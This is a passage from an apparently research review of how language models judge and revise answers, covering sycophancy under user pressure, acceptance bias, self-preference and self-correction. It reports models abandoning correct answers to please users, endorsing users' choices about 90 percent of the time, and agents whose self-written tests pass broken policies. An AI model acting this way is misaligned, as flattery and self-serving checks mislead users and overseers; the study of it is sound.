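Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, tested something close to the last row. They assembled 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs, taking 98 from textbooks and writing the other 102. Thirteen models first solved the problems and then read correct solutions from an imaginary student. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, said that friends and the professor disagreed with it and that it didn't match the textbook's answer key, and asked where the mistake was.

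The models rejected between 1.6 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0 percent (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. When the student's work contained an error and the student asked only "Is my work correct?", every model found the faulty step at least 90 percent of the time. A model with a general bias toward approval would have confirmed the correct work and missed the errors.

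Models that solved more problems weren't always better at withstanding the student's pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.0 percent of the problems but rejected a quarter of the correct solutions to the problems it had solved. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5 percent but confirmed 76.0 percent of all the correct solutions despite the student's objections.

Some of these rejections may not be sycophancy. The student reports that an answer key disagrees, which is evidence as well as pressure, and a human tutor might also look for a mistake after hearing it. Apostolakis and colleagues also did not ask about correct work neutrally, so some models might have rejected it anyway. The planted errors were easy to locate, since nearly all were in the first or second step. Most of the models are commercial and of unknown size, so the results show how deference can lead a model to reject an answer, but they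 do not show how small judges behave.

### Sycophancy and model size

Early studies found more sycophancy in larger models. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to follow misleading hints, and suggests that they did so because they had done poorly on the same questions without hints. More recent work on factual questions mostly finds less sycophancy in larger models.

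Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, made the broadest comparison within model families. They gave 14 models about 42,000 short factual questions, first alone and then with a user's right or wrong opinion. The models included Llama 3 in four sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Ministral 3 with 3, 8 and 14 billion. The main measure was the share of initially right answers that became wrong when the user suggested a wrong one. This share fell as models grew, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off. Small models therefore seem to be more sycophantic on factual questions, and many small judges are in the 1 to 10 billion range, where size matters most.

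The rate averaged 19.5 percent across topics. When the user suggested the *right* answer, 4.5 percent of right answers still became wrong, which is a rough estimate of how often answers change for reasons other than agreement. The rate also varied with difficulty, from 11 percent on the easiest science questions to 47 percent on the hardest, even though it counts only answers that were initially right. A small model may therefore abandon more right answers because it was less confident in them, not because it is more inclined to agree with the user. The design also doesn't control for the effect of a wrong answer merely appearing in the prompt, which by itself lowered accuracy in andrejfsantos's experiment.

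Training can matter as much as size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) compares five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters using an internal measure of resistance to sycophancy. In each generation with two models, the larger one scores higher, but two 4-billion-parameter models from different generations score 13.1 and 6.4. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to social cues, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

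*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports contrary evidence from hard arithmetic, where stronger models followed wrong hints more often than weaker ones. GPT-3.5 never followed them on these problems, but did on 24 to 32 percent of easier ones. The paper argues that altering a correct calculation to fit a wrong hint takes skill that weaker models lack. But this argument rests on an analysis of only eight failures, so it is weak evidence that large judges are more sycophantic in general.

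These studies all measure what happens to a model's own answers, and a judge's verdicts may behave differently. In Tu and colleagues' study, the verdicts depended less clearly on the judge's size. When shown the reasoning for Qwen3-8B's Natural Questions answers, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 92 percent of the wrong ones and Llama-3.1-70B accepted 74 percent. Among the Qwen3 judges, the rate fell only from 86 percent at 8 billion parameters to 81 percent at 14 billion and 80 percent at 32 billion.

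### Does the small-model pattern deserve the name?

One could reasonably call a small judge's readiness to approve answers "sycophancy". The solver's reasoning expresses a belief, often in the first person, and the judge accepts that belief even when it is wrong. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* suggests that the same preference training could produce both this behaviour and sycophancy towards users. Small models also yield more readily to users' opinions about facts than larger ones do.

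However, the judge's approval doesn't seem to depend on having someone to please. In a further experiment by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 percent of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. When it acted as an outside judge and was shown the same answers with their reasoning, it accepted 61.7 percent. Four irrelevant sentences also undid the effect of the reasoning, although the solver's belief hadn't changed. If the judge had been deferring to the solver, those sentences should have had less effect.

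Judges also usually assess text written by another model, and Seo and colleagues found that an opinion attributed to ChatGPT swayed models less than one attributed to a friend, an expert or an article. The most influential wording was "we think", which presents the opinion as one the model already shares. A prompt that asks whether an answer is correct doesn't present the answer that way.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's inability to rule out a wrong answer can be mistaken for sycophancy. The researchers tested whether models would adopt a wrong answer to a logic puzzle after a user pushed it for three turns. For each puzzle, they calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule that answer out. Eight models with their reasoning switched off adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 percent of conversations when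 one clue was enough, and in 48.0 percent when 12 or 16 were needed.

On the harder puzzles, the models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5 percent of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5 percent of those about puzzles they could. If two models both had these rates, but one could solve 90 percent of the puzzles and the other 30 percent, the first would adopt the wrong answer in about 7 percent of conversations and the second in about 26 percent. The weaker model would look nearly four times as sycophantic, although the two respond to the user in the same way on puzzles they can solve and on puzzles they can't.

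When nobody has given an opinion, a small judge's tendency to accept the answers it is shown is better called "acceptance bias" than "sycophancy", because "acceptance bias" doesn't imply that the model is trying to please someone. "Sycophancy" should refer only to the change in verdicts when a person's view is added to the prompt, and even some of that change may occur because the model doesn't know the answer.

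Yang and colleagues reran two of the models they had tested, with as much reasoning as the settings allowed. Both then solved nearly all the harder puzzles, and neither adopted a wrong answer in any of about 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems. But one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, endorsed users' personal choices about 90 percent of the time, as it had before. The extra reasoning removed the concessions that came from not knowing the answer, and barely changed Luna's habit of agreeing about matters with no right answer. Neither model is known to be small, and a small model given the same time to reason might still fail to solve the puzzles.

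## What changes when the answer is the model's own

A model may have more trouble judging its own answer than one from another source because it can repeat the mistake it made when answering, as when it misreads the baker's problem twice. This can happen even if the model doesn't favor its own work.

When a model checks its own answers by solving the problem again and accepting those that match, it is most likely to accept the answer it gives most often. Suppose it answers a problem with 280, which is wrong, in 80 percent of its attempts and with 56, which is right, in the other 20 percent. Out of 100 of its own answers, it would accept 64 of the 80 wrong ones and 4 of the 20 right ones, so the share of right answers would fall from 20 percent before the check to about 6 percent among those accepted. On a problem that the model gets right 80 percent of the time, the same check would raise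 the share from 80 to 94 percent.

An outside judge of equal overall ability might find the baker's problem easy and other problems hard. If it reached 56 in 80 percent of its attempts and 280 in the rest, it would accept 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The share of right answers would then rise from 20 percent of those it was shown to 50 percent of those it accepted.

Agents that write their own tests can fail in the same way. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents wrote policies for playing video games and tests for those policies. All 35 finished policies passed at least 70 percent of their own tests, but 15 played worse than random. Some agents found a useful policy but lost it in later edits, and their changed tests were based on the same mistaken assumptions as the new policy.

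A language model also assigns a high probability to its own text, because it writes by choosing words that it rates as probable. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges in effect treat this probability as quality, and so prefer text from their own model or its family.

Some models check their work while solving a problem. Any mistakes left in their answers got past that check, so a second check by the same model may miss them too.

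### Judging itself, its family and strangers

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, from school mathematics and sudoku to graduate-level science questions. Their main results come from the 21 models that had undergone post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sixteen of these have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so it never identified an answer as the judge's own.

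Verifier gain is the improvement from keeping only the answers a model accepts. It was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from judging themselves. They also accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

Some of this would happen without any bias. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. If half the solver's answers are right, keeping only the accepted ones raises accuracy by 19 points. If 90 percent are right, it raises accuracy by only 5 points, because there are few errors to remove. A strong solver's errors are also harder to detect, and in self-evaluation a better judge is always judging a better solver's answers.

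Lu and colleagues found better evidence for bias by measuring how similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, using 12 models with at most 14 billion parameters. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, whether the two models came from the same family or different ones. Across families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity increased.

A further analysis replaced similarity with the probability that the judge gives to the solver's text. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the analysis subtracted the average probability that all the judges gave to each solver's text. Judges still accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text they found more probable. This fits the idea that judges check familiar-looking answers less strictly. But the correction adjusts only for differences between solvers, so a judge that gave every text a high probability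 and also accepted nearly everything could produce the same correlation.

Some cross-family pairs also have a common origin, because the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest reasoning models gain little from self-evaluation because they already check their work unprompted. They searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search doesn't show whether the checks caught any errors. Some matches may also not be checks at all, since "wait" has other uses, but the difference between model families is far too large for that to explain.

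Post-training made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families. However, both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging their own work.

### Why older models seemed to gain more with size

Song and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They had each model write 128 answers to each question and score them, then kept the answers with the best scores. The *generation-verification gap*, much like verifier gain, is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. With some scoring methods, self-evaluation helped more in models that had used more computation in pre-training, the first stage of training.

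That trend appeared only in the *relative* gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for improvement. If filtering takes one model from 40 to 50 percent and another from 80 to 88, the first gains more points (10 against 8) but closes only a sixth of the distance to 100 percent, while the second closes two fifths. Song and colleagues apply this calculation to each question and then average the results. They found no similar trend in the ordinary gap, which, like verifier gain, is measured in percentage points.

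The models also differed. Song and colleagues used base models, which haven't had post-training, from families no newer than Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from self-evaluation in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that rarely check themselves unprompted. A separate check can help more if a model doesn't check its work while solving, provided the model can carry out that check.

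On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models (Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B) gained nothing or lost accuracy from self-evaluation under nearly every way of scoring, although they solved some of the problems. A small gain from self-evaluation can therefore mean either that a model can't check its answers or that it has already checked them.

Self-evaluation can still be useful in a small reasoning model. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each question, filtered them with its own verdicts and trained on the rest. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose by 10.0 and 6.7 points. Comparing it with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the filtering from that of the extra training.

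### The same error in the model's reply or the user's message

Lu and colleagues' judges read their own answers as if a student had written them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue, and counted how often its final answer was correct.

The trivial questions are ones like "What is 1 + 1?", with the wrong answer 3. GPT-4.1 wrote the errors in the school problems, while the competition problems contain real mistakes that a language model made. The table shows average results for 14 open models, none of which used long reasoning.

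| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 competition problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply ÷ share corrected in user's message)

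Self-Correction Bench found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output, even when they can correct the same error in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent, so the models could often correct an error that they would otherwise have left alone.

Large models have the blind spot too. The blind spot was 83 to 97 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the questions, and 32 to 69 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model, averaged 41.4 percent. A larger model isn't always better at correcting its own errors. With their long reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7 percent of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-32B only 4.5 percent.

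Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show finished answers. In the ordinary assistant datasets Tsui examined, at least half the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however". Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a dataset with many corrections. On the school problems, the share of errors the model corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. But the share it corrected in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which also makes the blind spot look smaller.

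The experiment doesn't quite show that a model approves its own errors. When it replies to a user's message, the model may work out the answer again, but after its own finished answer it can just stop. "Wait" makes stopping less natural and suggests that something is wrong. Since every item contained an error, this suggestion was always correct, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

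Tsui also altered Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity so that the model processed an error in its own reply more like one in a user's message. Its correction rate on the school problems rose from 1.9 percent to as much as 31.4 percent, while with a random change of the same strength it reached only 2.8 percent. The text's position in the conversation therefore affects whether the model corrects an error. Tsui doesn't claim that the model recognises the text as its own.

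Tsui also took real mistakes that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9 percent of its mistakes in one collection of mathematics problems, and only 12.4 percent when Tsui left out the olympiad-level problems. Presenting a small model's mistake as someone else's rarely helps if the model can't solve the problem. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B was no stricter with its own answers when it acted as an outside judge.

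### Preferring its own answer to a better one

When a model judges two answers and chooses its own, it may be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call it *legitimate self-preference* when a model chooses its own right answer over a wrong one, and *harmful self-preference* when it chooses its own wrong answer over a right one.

In one study, 11 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The table shows how often the Qwen2.5 judges preferred their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right.

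| Judge | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more biased on the problems they get wrong, though they get fewer wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer over another, and exactly one of the two was right, its own was right 97.3 percent of the time.

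The 86.2 percent average is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally. The rate was 100 percent against five of the weaker opponents, but each of those figures probably comes from very few cases, since those models would seldom have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B failed. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the rate was 53.3 percent.

The paper also seems to count ties inconsistently. When Qwen2.5-3B compared its mathematics answers with Llama-3.2-1B's, every preference for its own answer was legitimate, according to the tables, yet it also preferred its own wrong answer in 72.7 percent of the cases where the other was right. Under the paper's definitions, these can't both be true. The harmful rates probably come from a forced choice with no ties, where guessing would give 50 percent. Qwen2.5-3B's rates are close to that, as is its overall accuracy as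 a judge (47 to 54 percent), so it may not particularly favor its own answers.

Writing out some reasoning first reduced the rate of harmful self-preference on the mathematics problems from 56.9 to 19.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 71.0 to 56.2 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The smaller judge probably didn't have a fixed preference for its own answers, since a little reasoning changed its choice so often.

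### Choosing among its own answers

A model can also write several answers and pick one. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model of unpublished size, wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right for 47 problems (54.7 percent), but the model picked a right one for only 36 (41.9 percent). Jain reports that this recovered 36 percent of the possible improvement over a random pick, which implies that a random pick would have been right about 35 percent of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43 percent of the possible improvement.

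Jain argues that the shortfall grows as models get better at solving, because the stronger of the two models tested left more right answers unpicked, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The shortfall also doesn't show that models are biased towards their own answers, since the model wrote all eight answers and such a bias wouldn't favour one over another.

Outside judges made little difference. A stronger model from another family raised the result by 3.5 points (three of 86 problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Most of the shortfall remained even with the stronger judge, so picking the right answer to a hard problem is apparently also difficult for a model that did not write the answers.

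### Separating smallness from self-judgement

To find out whether a judge favours its own wrong answers, researchers also need to know how it treats wrong answers it didn't write. Suppose a model prefers its own answer of 280 to the correct answer, 56. If it also prefers another model's wrong answer to 56, it has trouble judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to four earlier experiments. It takes cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaces that answer with another model's answer that was also worse. Only the judge's extra preference for its own answer counts as bias. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

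| Judge | Preference for its own worse answer | Extra preference over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were the most likely to choose their own answer when it was worse, but they were just as likely to choose another model's worse answer. The larger judges made fewer of these mistakes, but a larger share of them depended on whose answer it was. On multiple-choice questions about long texts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to choose their own wrong answer than another model's.

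Roytburg and colleagues write in their introduction that a judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6 percent of measured self-preference on average. Their abstract uses the same number for a different claim, so the results for individual models are safer to rely on. The control also has limits, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, and three language models judged which AlpacaEval answers were worse. If the other model's writing is much like the judge's, the subtraction may also remove some real preference for familiar text.

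Most of a small model's trouble with its own answers seems to come from weak judging. It makes much the same mistakes with other models' answers, and it can't correct most of its own errors even when they appear in a user's message. When it judges its own answers, it can also repeat the mistakes it made in writing them, accept familiar solutions more easily, and fail to reopen an answer it has finished. Large models have these problems too, and may prefer their own work even more strongly.

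The boundary between the two groups may shift. The Qwen3 models that check themselves unprompted include one with only 0.6 billion parameters. As small models learn to check while solving, more of their remaining errors will be ones that their own checks have already missed.

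## What happens when a model revises its answer on its own verdict

In self-correction, a model acts on its own verdicts by rewriting the answers it rejects, so a mistaken verdict can do harm. Whether self-correction raises accuracy depends on the rewriting as well as the judging, because a rewrite can be better or worse than the answer it replaces.

### What one round gains and loses

Two more rates are needed to work out the effect. The *repair rate* is the share of rejected wrong answers that become right, and the *damage rate* is the share of rejected right answers that become wrong. If *a* is again the share of answers that are right at the start, then

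net change = (1 − *a*) × error detection rate × repair rate − *a* × (1 − true acceptance rate) × damage rate

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use a formula of this form. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 |
| Rejected by the judge | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| Changed by the revision | 24 spoiled (60%) | 15 repaired (25%) |

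The model ended with 791 right answers, a loss of 0.9 percentage points. It rejected wrong answers at six times the rate of right ones, but accuracy fell because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, and rejected right answers became wrong more often than rejected wrong answers became right. To break even at these revision rates, it would have to reject wrong answers at 9.6 times the rate of right ones. If only half the answers had been right at the start, the model's actual rejection and revision rates would have produced a gain of just over 2 points.

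The judge in this example is useful for selecting answers. Of the 900 it accepts, 760 are right, so its verifier gain is 4.4 points. But the revision lowers accuracy, because 40 of the 100 rejected answers were right before it and only 31 are right after. It would be better to flag the rejected answers for a person than to let the model rewrite them.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that a model must become more accurate by revising its answers on its own verdicts if those verdicts are rarely enough wrong. In its experiments, even models with a few million parameters benefited from training to check their own multiplication and Sudoku.

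If a judge approves every answer, both parts of the formula are zero and nothing changes. Acceptance bias can therefore make self-correction useless but not harmful. If accuracy falls, the model has rejected right answers and changed them to wrong ones.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider. One of them, OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters), came very close to approving all its answers. It solved 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems at first and the same 533 after reconsidering. It explicitly kept 869 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default, so the lack of change came partly from the software's rule.

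The best-known accuracy losses from self-revision are in larger models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B to review and redo their answers. After two rounds, every model had lost accuracy on every dataset it was tested on. Llama-2-70B fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent on GSM8K after a single round, so it must have changed at least about 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. With a different review prompt, it fell only to 58.0 percent.

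Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues point out that some of them used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. If revision stops whenever the answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent when the answer key was used this way, and fell to 74.7 percent when it wasn't.

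### Gains that depend on a poor start

Self-correction doesn't always lower accuracy. In Zhang's experiments, it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but for only 10 of 28 on the math problems in GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 11.2 points on the causal test by correcting 301 wrong answers while changing 50 right answers to wrong ones.

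Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. When the instructions encouraged switching more strongly, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, going from 17.4 to 43.0 percent. It corrected 35 percent of its wrong answers but changed 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had started at 80 percent with the same two rates, it would have lost about 8 points.

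The 17.4 percent is odd, since Llama-3.1-8B normally solves most GSM8K problems. Many of its first answers may have been cut off or written in a form that the marking software couldn't read. A second attempt would then look like a correction even if the model already had the right answer.

### Corrections that only repair the format

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and on Gemma-4-12B. They separated accuracy changes where both the first and revised answers were readable from changes caused by an answer becoming readable or unreadable. The table shows some results. MMLU and ARC are sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science.

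| Model and questions | First answers unreadable | Total change | Change where both answers were readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 points | −2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | 6.3% | −2.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | 4.3% | −4.0 points | −4.7 points |
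| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | 3.0% | +1.0 points | −0.3 points |

Nearly all of the large gains came from answers that became readable. Formatting can also cause losses. Qwen3.5-2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with prompts that often made the models run out of tokens before giving an answer, and 1.7 points with better prompts.

The split may understate how much the models corrected wrong answers, because an unreadable first answer could also have been wrong. To check this, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to end it with a readable answer. The gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 10.5 to 4.8 for Qwen3.5-4B. So formatting accounts for more than half of each gain, and some of the rest may come from correcting wrong answers.

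On the same three sets of questions, the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models changed 4.5 to 19.9 percent of their readable answers, and in five of the six tests of these two models, the changes did more harm than good. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models changed at most 3.1 percent, much like a judge that approves everything. With only two models in each group, these results don't establish a size at which the behaviour changes.

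### A 15-point loss in a 4-billion-parameter model

Kim's *SIEVE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested self-correction in six Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 models of 2 to 31 billion parameters. The models solved GSM8K problems and wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, under four conditions:

- nobody checked the answer
- the model checked its own answer with a simple prompt
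- the model's check was set up as a separate role from solving
- Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a stronger outside model, checked the answer

The simple self-check improved none of the six models on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B lost less, and their confidence intervals overlapped the result without a check, so their losses could be due to chance. On HumanEval, the Gemma models appeared to gain, but those intervals overlapped too.

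A loss of 15.5 points means at least 15.5 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's answers went from right to wrong. Accepting answers too readily can't explain these changes, because the model must have either rejected the right answer or, when asked to check it, replaced it with something the software marked wrong.

The loss probably isn't a fixed property of the model, though. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, where it gained 1.0 point with their better prompts and lost 6.8 points with prompts that led to cut-off answers. Nearly all of the 6.8-point loss came from unreadable revisions. Kim's larger loss could have a similar cause, or the prompt may have encouraged the model to find fault.

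Small judges can reject many right answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemma 3 models as judges of 50 right and 50 wrong answers to logic puzzles about who is lying. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted only 52 percent of the right answers, and the 1-billion-parameter model only 32 percent. The smaller model's verdicts were correct 51 percent of the time overall. It rejected right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so using its verdicts to decide which answers to revise would be close to choosing at random.

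### A stronger judge can fail too

If the model's own verdicts cause the loss, using a stronger model's verdicts could reduce it, but the stronger model can also misjudge answers. In Kim's experiment, the outside judge rejected between 0.0 and 14.4 percent of correct GSM8K answers in the first round, depending on which model had written them. It also accepted up to 89.5 percent of wrong answers from Gemma models.

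The worst acceptance rate for wrong answers, 89.5 percent, may come from a small number of answers, because a good solver leaves few wrong ones to judge. For example, accepting 17 of 19 wrong answers would give that rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 97 percent. A judge that rejected 14.4 percent of right answers and only 10.5 percent of wrong ones would do worse than chance, but these two extremes may come from different solvers.

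Gemini-3 Flash also appears lenient on a quite different task. *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams of AI agents in which one agent has to verify the others' work. Gemini-3 Flash approved 77 percent of the runs that had failed, the highest share among the verifiers compared. Overall, the verifiers approved 49.4 percent of failed runs and rejected only 6.6 percent of successful ones. These rates come from the 1,083 runs that produced a verdict, and another 942 produced none.

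### SCORE: training the reviser and changing the judge

To find out whether the judge or the reviser was holding small models back, Zhang and colleagues (the 2024 group, a different Zhang from the one who tested 29 models) changed them separately. They used Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, and trained each to revise its own mistakes with a procedure called SCORE:

1. The model writes ten solutions to each training question, and the researchers label them by their final answers.
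2. The model sees one of its wrong solutions next to a right one for the same question, and writes feedback on every step of the wrong one.
3. A program discards feedback that skips a step, copies one inaccurately or doesn't end with the right answer.
4. The model tries to correct its wrong solution using the remaining feedback, and the researchers keep only the feedback that leads to the right answer.
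5. The researchers train the model to write the feedback on the first error and the corrected solution, this time without a right solution to look at.

For the baker's rolls, the model would see the solution that ends in 280 beside the one that ends in 56. It would only have to identify the extra subtraction in the second solution and explain why it is there. Even so, most of the feedback was unusable. On GSM8K, 26 percent of Llama's feedback and 9 percent of Gemma's passed both filters.

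Training made the models better at revising. The researchers tested this by using the answer key as a perfect judge, so that the models revised only wrong answers. Under this condition, training raised Gemma's repair rate on GSM8K from 2.1 to 17.4 percent and Llama's from 4.0 to 14.0 percent.

How much revision helped depended on the judge. Gemma initially solved 36.3 percent of the GSM8K problems. After revision, its accuracy was 36.7 percent with its own trained judge, 42.5 percent with GPT-4 and 47.4 percent with the answer key. Llama likewise gained 0.3 points with its own judge and 4.2 with GPT-4. More training data for the reviser helped only when the judge was strong.

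Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's verdicts raised scores by an average of 14.6 percent across both models and five datasets. This is a relative improvement, equal to 6.3 percentage points. Almost a third of the total relative improvement comes from one result, Gemma's rise from 27.1 to 39.2 percent on 181 mathematics problems. Without it, the average relative improvement is about 11 percent.

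The models' own judges sent too few answers for revision. Gemma got 63.7 percent of the GSM8K problems wrong, but its judge flagged only 27.9 percent of all answers. This is partly because the researchers set each judge's threshold to give the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. If a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones well, the safest threshold leaves most answers unrevised. The near-zero gains therefore show that the judges had little useful information, and that the thresholds kept their poor judgments from lowering accuracy.

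Without that protection, revision can lower accuracy. After further training, Llama-2-13B solved 42.7 percent of the problems. Revising on its own judge's verdicts changed this by 0.1 points, but revising on GPT-3.5's verdicts lowered it by 11.2 points, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher F1 score (59.7 against 47.3). For accuracy to fall that far, GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least 26 percent of the right answers. A judge's F1 score doesn't show whether revising on its verdicts will lose more right answers than it gains. The reviser probably made the drop larger, because its training examples all began with a wrong solution and taught it to find a fault.

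The paper's title attributes poor self-correction to weak judges, and the comparison with GPT-4 supports this. But better verdicts alone would not have made the trained models good at self-correction, at least on mathematics. Even with a perfect judge, they corrected less than a fifth of their wrong GSM8K answers, compared with about 55 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

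### When the model has seen the correct answer

Models may struggle to repair their answers because they don't know the correct one. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested this with eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about sport. Whenever a model answered wrongly, the researchers showed it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences without revealing that answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

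For the baker's rolls, a good hint would be "Check whether the question asks for the rolls sold or the rolls left." The models rarely wrote hints this useful. Many were too general, illogical or empty, and accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. As in the earlier test of adding "Wait", every item started with a wrong answer, so a hint could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the whole effect comes from correcting wrong answers.

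Some of the 4.4-point gain probably didn't come from the hints. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that their previous answer was wrong and asked for another, which produced an average gain of 2.45 points. Much of that gain came from questions with few possible answers, where ruling one out helps a lot. The sports questions have only two possible answers, so telling a model that one is wrong reveals the other. On the two mathematics datasets with numerical answers, retrying gained less than 1 point on average. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the retry test covered only 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

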